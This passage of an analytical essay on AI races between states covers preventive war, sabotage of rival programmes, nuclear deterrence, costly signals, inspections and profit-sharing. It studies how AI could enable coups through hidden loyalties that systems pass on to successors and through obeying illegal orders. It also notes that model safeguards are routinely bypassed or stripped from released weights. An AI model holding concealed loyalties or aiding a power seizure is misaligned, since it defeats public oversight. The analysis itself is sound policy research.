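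A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is easier to believe than a threat to invade, because the attacker would lose much less. But in Debs and Monteiro's model, the less an attacker would lose, the less suspicion it needs to justify attacking. In a race for AI, a government could almost always find enough grounds for suspicion. Governments might then constantly sabotage ordinary research, which would make sabotage a poor deterrent.

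In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, doubts that the threat would work. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In his view, intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He also argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike.

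His point about hundreds of targets is strongest against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry. Disrupting only the most advanced project would require far less sabotage, but limited sabotage usually causes only a temporary delay. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. No war followed, but Iran went on enriching uranium, and fifteen years later Israel bombed its nuclear sites. A delay of a few months could change who wins a close AI race, but it would not determine who leads a decade later.

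Mazarr's argument about timing is harder to answer. If the threat of sabotage ends once a state has superintelligence, a government that fears sabotage has a reason to hurry and hide its work. Its rival then has a reason to act earlier and on weaker evidence. Mazarr and his colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research with near paranoia. A Lowy Institute commentary expects fear to lead to the early launch of an unsafe system, the effect Tan describes. Both early sabotage and early launch would be forms of seizure.

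Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the nuclear comparison backwards. The Cold War was stable because neither superpower could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides stay safe only if each can strike the other's programme first.

AI rivalry is hard to compare with the nuclear standoff because data centres play two roles. In the nuclear standoff, cities were vulnerable but missile submarines were not, so a nation could hurt its rival without being able to disarm it. A large data centre is part of the civilian economy, like a city, but it is also where a state would develop the capability that its rival fears. Damaging it is therefore both a punishment and a way to disarm the state that owns it.

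Mazarr proposes dispersing, concealing and protecting such facilities to make them harder to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, along with defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading the work over several hardened data centres, so that no single site is critical.

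This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Resilience is the better choice if the main danger is a mistaken attack, because a government that cannot easily lose its programme can wait for better information. But resilience also makes a secret or reckless bid for dominance harder to stop, so it is the worse choice if that is the main danger. If one government moves its research underground first, the other cannot tell whether the aim is to survive an attack or to finish a project without interruption.

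### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

The United States and China can each retaliate with nuclear weapons if attacked. As long as that remains true, even a very large lead in AI would not let either country safely invade the other. Fearon defends this view in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or shoot down whatever was left. Fearon thinks AGI would not make either reliable. The task is extremely complex, nobody could test the plan in realistic conditions, and the defender has many ways to respond, such as using decoys, moving weapons unpredictably, keeping command systems off computer networks, or finding other ways to deliver a bomb.

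Even an attacker that could reliably find and destroy individual submarines could still miss one. If a state has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of missing at least one is about 40 per cent, assuming the outcomes are independent. With 99 per cent reliability, it is still almost 10 per cent, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The outcomes may not be independent, because one flaw in an untested system could make every attack fail, which should also make a government cautious.

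OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, give a reason to doubt that submarines will stay hidden. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea detection ten times as fast, which would produce a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one was deployed, the science would have advanced to a point it would otherwise have reached fifty years after the end of the submarines' planned service life.

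This is an illustration, not a forecast, and research on hiding submarines might speed up too. A state that could detect submarines would still have to destroy them all. Fearon therefore has the better argument about a surprise attack in the near future. His case is weaker over several decades, because a defender can prepare decoys only against detection methods it can imagine.

Nuclear weapons also leave part of the motive for attack in place. China could deter an American invasion and still fear economic dependence, the kind of danger Fearon saw behind the war over Kuwait. The United States could fear the same if their positions were reversed. But a state that can retaliate can refuse demands that threaten its survival, which favours peace by keeping its future chance in the condition for war from falling close to zero. The danger of nuclear retaliation also favours peace because it raises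 the losses from fighting.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) weigh the same considerations in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and reach a less comfortable conclusion. They first give reasons to doubt that there would be a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and attacking its data centres would mean going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

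Governments have risked nuclear war to avoid a shift in power. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States confronted the Soviet Union for installing missiles in Cuba. They think a government would be most likely to take a similar risk if it could see its rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. During the Cuban crisis, President Kennedy considered bombing the missile sites but chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, time to withdraw the missiles. A government facing a rival close to superintelligence could do something similar only if it had an equivalent of a blockade and enough time for it to work.

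Rendall and colleagues describe other ways a war could start without anyone planning a preventive attack. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island, so an AI race could turn a crisis there into a war. If one side had secretly broken into the other's computer systems, both might enter a confrontation expecting to win. Governments might also let AI systems make more nuclear decisions to save time. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to retaliate, is a precedent.

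These arguments make a war by miscalculation seem more likely than a deliberate attack on a rival's AI programme. They also suggest that sabotage may still be a real risk even if Burdette and Demelash are right that war is unlikely. A covert operation costs less than a war, and the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible. Data centres have already been physically attacked during a wider conflict, when Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. However, Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI, and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

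### When belief is enough

The argument that a country must build superintelligence first, because the winner will dominate the world, also gives every other country a reason to stop it. If the loser's survival is at stake, a rational rival will not simply accept second place. The race is therefore dangerous by the argument's own assumptions, and a government that makes a more convincing case for winning will frighten its rival more.

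All of this applies even if the assumptions are false. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller separates what AGI can do from what leaders believe it can do. Even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, a government may attack because it thinks its rival is close to being able to launch one. The invasion of Iraq showed how much damage acting on a mistaken belief about weapons can do.

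How much risk of general war a leader should accept in attacking a rival depends strongly on how likely the leader thinks the rival is to gain dominance otherwise. Suppose the leader thinks that an attack has an even chance of preventing that dominance, and that a general war would be twice as bad as living under it. The leader should then accept a risk of general war only if it is less than a quarter of the estimated probability that the rival will become dominant without an attack.

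| Belief that the rival will gain dominance if left alone | Largest acceptable risk of general war |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% |

The rival's AI may be equally capable in all three rows. A sceptical leader should reject an attack with a 1 per cent chance of starting a general war, while a convinced one should accept a 15 per cent chance. If war would be twenty times as bad as domination, even the convinced leader should accept no more than 2 per cent. The decision therefore depends heavily on how bad leaders expect life under a dominant rival to be. A leader who expects the rival to destroy the country will see little difference between domination and war.

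*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions of a RAND exercise in which participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would have an advantage urged a more aggressive American response. This suggests that such beliefs do influence people's advice, but because the participants did not face the consequences, the exercise is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

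Real officials disagree about far more basic questions. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders, and none was confident of predicting how AI would affect security. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* examines how governments might respond to a rival that seems about to win the race. It suggests that such uncertainty could make the pressure to act especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

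For now, the United States and China seem to be acting cautiously. Mazarr finds that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but a politician can say this about an important industry without believing the loser will be at the winner's mercy.

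Mazarr expects the calm to last because he thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Neither side would then have a single moment when it could gain total dominance, and leaders on both sides could see this. His argument is plausible if progress stays gradual. But if a rival's AI suddenly advanced, leaders could change their minds within weeks, so today's attitudes are weak evidence of how they would behave in that case.

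This creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Clark points out that explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to attack. But keeping them ignorant is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that the complacency that makes preventive war less likely may also lead states to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Officials who learn only that AGI would be powerful have a reason to fear a rival's success. They also have reasons to hold back if they learn that an attack would probably fail and that an uncontrolled system would endanger both countries.

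Two contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection disagree about whether the period of uncertainty should be short. Sarah Kreps fears a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, and thinks a faster, more open race might reduce miscalculation. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's remedy depends on openness at least as much as on speed. A fast, secret race would give governments less time to correct their mistakes, and fear of being overtaken is one of the main reasons for secrecy.

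### Consolidation by the leading country

A country that reached AGI first might not need to attack anyone. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a small lead could become a decisive strategic advantage. The leader first automates AI research, so its systems help build better ones and its lead grows. It then uses these systems to interfere with its rivals' AI development while building an economic, industrial and finally military advantage, possibly followed by new kinds of weapons.

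The plan could fail because rivals might steal the leader's methods, which would make its advantage short-lived. It could also fail because even brilliant designs have to go through testing, procurement and production. Mazarr expects many benefits of advanced AI to take years to appear. Suppose a leader is one year ahead in software but needs two years to build a new factory and five to develop a new weapon. Its rival would catch up in software before the factory or the weapon was ready.

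The leader could avoid this only by making production much faster or slowing its rival down. Interfering with the rival's programme is probably the most important step in the plan, because software might be able to do it before any factory is finished. Consolidation abroad would then begin with the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from followers. The leader could also use milder means, such as restricting chip exports.

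Whether the leader would act out of fear depends on what it expects to happen if it does nothing. A leader that believes its lead will last anyway has no preventive motive. One that expects its rival to catch up within a year has a temporary monopoly and a reason to use it, as the United States did with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. So although belief in a durable first-mover advantage frightens the follower before anyone has AGI, it may reassure the leader afterwards. The most dangerous leader would be one that thinks it can make its lead permanent, but only if it acts soon.

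Followers can work this out too. Their commitment problem with the leader is worse than in ordinary power transitions, because a declining great power usually keeps some ability to resist, while the victim of a decisive strategic advantage by definition has none. This problem gives followers a reason to act while the leader is still vulnerable.

### Consolidation at home

The people who control the most advanced AI could also use it against their own country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger for Forethought in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that nobody has been able to seize or hold a state alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to help.

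In December 2024, for example, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers carried out their orders reluctantly, and enough legislators got into the building to vote the decree down within hours. If AI systems had done the soldiers' work and obeyed the president without question, this check might not have existed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could openly deploy systems loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, and those systems might pass it on as they help develop their successors. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI capabilities such as planning, persuasion, cyberattack and weapons design. The group might be a head of state and a few officials, military commanders, or the executives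 of a leading AI company.

Needing fewer people also makes a plot easier to hide. Suppose each participant has a 3 per cent chance of exposing it. A plot with 100 participants then has only a 5 per cent chance of staying secret, but one with 10 has a 74 per cent chance. Secrecy does not guarantee success. The danger comes from replacing people who might refuse illegal orders with systems that will obey them, since a machine that refused or reported such orders would be as much of an obstacle as a person.

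This argument explains how a small group could seize power more fully than it explains why the group would want to. Fear of losing position is one possible motive. A president may face prosecution after leaving office, as the rulers who captured courts did, and an executive may expect the government to take over the company. Exclusive access adds urgency because it is temporary. The group's chance of success falls once other companies have similar systems or the legislature learns what the group can do. The group therefore expects its power to decline, as a state with a temporary monopoly does.

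Ambition could produce the same behaviour. One test is whether the person would give up the plan in return for a believable guarantee of safety and a comfortable position, which should satisfy someone who acts from fear but will not satisfy someone who wants to rule. This test is hard to apply from outside, as Yoon's case shows. He had reason to fear a hostile parliament, but he said that he was protecting the country from forces sympathetic to North Korea. Historical evidence about leaders who cling to office therefore supports the view that fear is a common motive for seizing power, but it does not show that fear would be the main motive in an AI-enabled coup.

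Fear of a foreign rival can also help concentrate power, even if nobody at home fears losing office. A government that believes it is in a decisive race may combine the leading companies into one secret project, limit access to a few people and exempt them from ordinary oversight. It can defend each measure as a way to stay ahead or keep secrets from spies. Together, the measures create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about, which a later leader with different motives could use.

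They recommend nearly the opposite. Developers should build systems that refuse to help with a coup, independent experts should test them for hidden loyalties, and several institutions should have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that none can use them alone. Wider access makes it harder to keep secrets from a foreign rival, so the government would have to risk its rank abroad to limit what its own leaders could do at home.

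## What makes sharing the better choice

A government can safely give up part of its lead only if its rival has little to gain by exploiting the concession. The causes of seizure described above imply five conditions under which rules that protect the loser are the better choice.

| Condition | What could bring it about | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side expects a large decline | The side that is catching up accepts limits on its future strength, or the leader shares technology | Better methods let one side pull ahead anyway |
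| Moving first gains little | Dispersed, well-protected data centres and pledges not to strike | The same protection shelters a secret bid for dominance |
| Each side can check the other's programme | Inspections and tracking of AI chips | Inspectors learn secrets their government can exploit |
| Losing is survivable | Nuclear deterrence, resilient infrastructure and a share of the winner's gains | The winner stops paying or gets round the defences |
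| The rules will bind the winner | Deposits in outsiders' hands, or AI systems that refuse to help with an attack | The winner takes the deposit back or builds new systems |

One condition can partly make up for another. A country that could survive losing can accept less thorough inspections, for example. But the measures can also conflict. Protecting data centres conflicts with leaving them exposed, and Karl Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues' collection that sharing technology makes a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. He sees fewer drawbacks in spare capacity and better ways to trace cyberattacks, since neither threatens anybody.

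Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that they trust each other too little for this to be enough, and treats the promise as a base for further measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. Such a promise is very easy to make, so it would be most believable if both programmes were resilient enough to withstand a strike.

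### Promises by a future leader

The rules are hardest to enforce against a winner that has become much stronger than everyone else. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. The United States would still build powerful AI, but would make this promise to reduce its own risk of suffering a preventive attack.

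The promise might not last because power changes. A $100 billion penalty would hurt the United States today but might be trivial after AI had multiplied the size of the economy. Intentions also change, since elections bring in new leaders and great power may corrupt existing ones. Patell and Guest call these the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

A government can try to make its promise believable by accepting a cost, which political scientists call a costly signal. There are four kinds.

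| | It pays whatever it does later | What it pays depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **It pays now** | Sunk costs, such as the expense of building a base abroad | Reducible costs, such as a deposit it gets back if it keeps its promise |
| **It pays later** | Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of that base | Tied hands, such as damage to its reputation if it breaks its promise |

A government cannot show restraint by making a sacrifice that is the same whether or not it later keeps its promise. Suppose that dominating its rival is worth 10 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would leave either of them 5 worse off. The restrained government would sacrifice up to 5 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would sacrifice up to 15, because it would also keep its chance to dominate. As the required sacrifice rises, the restrained government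 is therefore the first to refuse, and an aggressive government that has made the sacrifice still gains 10 by breaking its promise.

A penalty for breaking the promise can work if it is at least 10, because even an aggressive government then gains nothing by attacking. In Patell and Guest's model, both kinds of government make the promise and keep it, so the rival does not need to find out which kind it faces. If the penalty is only 8, an aggressive government makes the promise and later breaks it for a net gain of 2.

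Reputation is unlikely to be worth that much. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest therefore consider having the United States make a deposit. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its adversary. The chips would stay there indefinitely, so the United States could not wait to get them back before attacking. It might try to recapture them, but would have to do so while fighting its adversary. The size of the deposit is a harder problem, because one large enough to deter an attack may be too large for any American government to accept.

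A foreclosure guarantee would make the attack impossible instead of just deterring it. American AI systems could lack the capabilities needed for domination, or refuse to use them even if the government ordered it. But users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. A system that refuses to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that help people design them, or help build a successor without the same limits. If every generation of AI systems had to pass the guarantee on to the next, people might be unable to correct a mistake in it, and somebody could use the same technique to make a malicious rule permanent.

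The guarantee could apply to weapons instead. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that fire only in response to an attack. The weapon would have to detect an attack, and both its owner and the enemy would have reasons to feed it false data. A missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace has a simpler task, because it only has to determine its own location. Either limit would have to cover most of the American arsenal, or the United States could attack with the rest.

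More ordinary measures include instructing AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over the use of force. The wording of such laws matters. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might not meet that definition, because it could involve no troops and be over in a day.

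### Why a doubtful rival is easier to reassure

None of this would fully reassure a rival that is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. Patell and Guest think real adversaries would be less certain, so reducing their fear might be enough. In the model, a rival attacks if the chance that a restrained American government turns aggressive is greater than the harm of war divided by the harm of domination. If domination would be five times as bad as war, the threshold is 20 per cent.

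The same rule applies to a rival with several doubts. The table compares a rival that is certain about American power with one that is not.

| What the rival believes | Convinced rival | Doubtful rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a decisive advantage is possible | 100% | 60% |
| Chance that the United States gets one, if it is possible | 100% | 70% |
| Chance that it would use it, before and after reassurance | 80%, then 45% | 80%, then 45% |
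| Overall danger, before and after reassurance | 80%, then 45% | 34%, then 19% |

The reassurance is equally persuasive in both cases, but it brings only the doubtful rival below 20 per cent. The promise may not need to be permanent, because a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does.

This argument relies on doubts that progress in AI could remove. If the doubtful rival comes to put the first two chances at 90 per cent each, the overall danger rises to 36 per cent, even though it thinks no worse of American intentions. However, the 20 per cent threshold assumes that an attack would certainly stop the American programme. If an attack had only an even chance of doing so, the threshold would be 40 per cent and the rival would still hold back. Protecting data centres therefore makes it more likely that an imperfect promise will be enough to prevent an attack.

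### How hedging makes cooperation believable

A rising state also has trouble convincing others that it will stay friendly. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that good behaviour by a weak state reveals little, because a hostile state would also behave well until it was stronger. A friendly state may be unwilling to prove its intentions by disarming, since this would expose it to other enemies. A rising state's motives can also be unclear. China's claims in the South China Sea may come from a sense of national identity, which matters little to the United States, or from a wish to control trade routes, which matters a great deal.

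Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, proposes that a declining state should partly contain a rising one even if the rising state cooperates. Suppose a hostile rising state can get 6 by challenging the existing order now, or 10 by pretending to accept it until it is stronger. It will pretend. If limited containment reduces the 10 to 5, it does better to challenge the order now, which reveals its hostility. A friendly state doesn't want to challenge the order, so it keeps cooperating. Its cooperation is now evidence that it is friendly, which gives the declining state less reason to start a preventive war. The drawback is that friendly states suffer some containment too.

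Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, find something similar when the declining state can choose any response from inaction to war. In their model, the option of a limited response prevents war and lets a rising state show its goals by holding back.

The historical evidence is more limited. In *The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder applies his theory to four cases, including Britain's responses to the rise of Germany and the United States. The cases largely fit the theory, but the leaders were mostly unaware that they could learn about a rising state's intentions by opposing or accommodating it. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how well a government could use hedging deliberately.

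American limits on chip exports to China resemble this kind of containment. They would reveal much less about a state's intentions if a hostile state could expect to gain a decisive advantage by waiting. If pretending were worth 100 in the example instead of 10, containment would have to remove more than 94 per cent of that value before the state preferred to challenge early. Hedging is more promising if AI shifts power gradually.

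### What inspectors would learn

Arms control is rare, even though it saves both sides money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, attributes this mainly to a trade-off in monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq, for example, had reason to fear that inspectors looking for banned weapons would also help the United States find Saddam Hussein.

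Suppose two countries need inspections with a 75 per cent chance of detecting a secret AI programme, as in the earlier example of hidden arming. More thorough inspections also reveal more about how each country trains its models and where its data centres are vulnerable, so neither will accept inspections with more than a 60 per cent chance of detection. No inspections can then meet both requirements. A technique that confirmed compliance without revealing training methods might raise the acceptable level to 80 per cent, which would leave a narrow range for agreement, between 75 and 80 per cent.

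Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are often identical and closely connected, so inspectors would need access to economic secrets as well as military ones. The Baruch Plan could forbid national enrichment plants, but a similar ban on data centres wouldn't work because ordinary companies need them. Inspectors would also have to rule out secret systems, which could mean tracking computing power across a whole country. Even a model that passed inspection might not stay safe, because anyone with access to its weights (the numbers that training produces) can cheaply remove its safeguards.

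Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to have distinctive hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. This would change one of Jervis's two variables, whether observers can tell offensive preparations from defensive or harmless ones. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products and shut non-compliant ones out of their markets.

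The idea suits drones better than AGI. A general-purpose model that runs a company's warehouses may also be able to plan an attack, even if it is labeled civilian. The cartel's members could also use their standards to keep competitors out, which would be a form of consolidation.

### Sharing the gains and surviving a loss

Rivals have less reason to race if the loser gets part of the prize. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any profits that are extremely large relative to the world economy. The insurance argument applies to companies here because the promise costs them little while such profits are unlikely.

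Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack added a windfall clause to a model of an AI race in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Companies benefited from joining in a wide range of cases, and joined more often when the race was more dangerous. They rarely wanted to leave after learning each other's capabilities, so in this model the agreement holds even when companies know how they rank.

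Sharing the prize with the losing company discourages racing more than giving the same share to charity. Suppose that winning is worth 10 and losing nothing, and that accelerating against a slower rival raises a company's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. Acceleration is then worth 3. If it also adds an expected loss of 1.5 from catastrophe, the company accelerates. A promise to give 40 per cent of the prize to charity reduces the gain to 1.8, which still exceeds the expected loss. If the 40 per cent goes to the losing company instead, the gain falls to 0.6 and mutual restraint becomes stable.

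Companies can also rewrite such promises before any windfall arrives. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any returns above that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in a 2025 restructuring, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26 per cent. The stake may turn out to be worth more than the original arrangement, but investors' returns are no longer limited.

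States have no higher authority, such as an attorney general, to enforce agreements between them. Mueller advises that rewards between states work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour, so yearly payments would be safer than a single transfer. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could still stop paying, and money would not protect the loser from the winner's demands.

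Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy is meant to make losing the race to AGI less dangerous, not to win the race or slow it down. It recommends resilience and defences to help the United States avoid disaster and keep its options open however the race goes. The strategy does not require China's consent, and China could adopt it too. Its main weakness is that each country would have to prepare for weapons that do not yet exist.

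Coming second may also matter less than people think. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries are competing in a marathon as well as a sprint, and that the marathon is about the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. If so, a country that gets AGI later but uses it more safely could still do well. Participants in Predd and colleagues' exercise wanted the American government to be able to judge quickly whether a rival's AGI would bring a lasting advantage. This ability would be especially useful if the advantage wouldn't last, because knowing that could prevent a desperate response.

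### The dialogue between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

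The two governments announced only a way to communicate and further talks, not limits on AI, inspections or a division of the gains. The channel could still prevent a misunderstanding. If an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other without orders, the first country's government could explain the attack before the other prepared to retaliate. This would reduce the fear of a first strike, but it would not help a government that expects to fall behind.

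Private assurances in such talks are easy to give, so they prove little about either government's intentions. Patell and Guest still think regular diplomacy helps with the type shift problem, because each meeting gives a rival more evidence about whether intentions have changed. It also gives officials the contacts they would need to negotiate commitments that demand more of each side, including the understanding on the pace of AI that Amodei asked for.

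### Three pairs of rivals

Suppose a rival is about to catch up with a leader, which expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 70 per cent today to 50 per cent. The future counts five times as much as the present, and the two sides would lose 0.5 in total from war. The left-hand side of the earlier condition for war is then 0.7 + 5 × 0.2, or 1.7. This is more than 1.5, so the leader attacks.

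An equal split would not stop the leader from attacking, because it fears what the rival will demand later. If the rival accepted limits on its chips that left the leader with a 60 per cent chance, the total would fall to 1.2 and peace would be possible. These limits would not be impartial, because they would preserve part of the leader's advantage, and they would fail if the rival found a way to do more with fewer chips. The rival could instead make itself harder to attack. If this raised the total cost of war to 0.8, the leader would need more than 1.8 to justify attacking.

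Evenly matched rivals with visible programmes are much better placed to share. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning now and expects to keep it. Striking first would raise that chance to 60 per cent, but each side would lose 0.15 from the war itself, so an equal split is stable. Neither can gain by arming in secret. They may still race if a small lead decides the outcome. Payments from the winner to the loser would make racing less attractive, but the rivals would need to agree on the payments and a way to enforce them before either pulls ahead.

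Suppose the same two rivals hide their programmes, and each has a 40 per cent chance of detecting the other's. As in the earlier example, a programme costs 0.1 and would transfer 0.4 to its owner, and war would cost 0.2 in total. A secret programme has an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, which is more than it costs. Both rivals are therefore tempted to start one, and each may attack because it suspects the other.

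Inspections would have to raise the chance of detection to 75 per cent, and the rivals may consider such inspections too intrusive. They could instead reduce what a secret programme can win. If better defences cut the transfer from 0.4 to 0.15, the transfer would be smaller than the loss from war, and each side would rather tolerate the other's programme than attack it. Both would still build a programme, because the 0.15 it could win is more than the 0.1 needed to build it. Defences could therefore prevent war without an agreement to share, and give the rivals time to find inspections both could accept.
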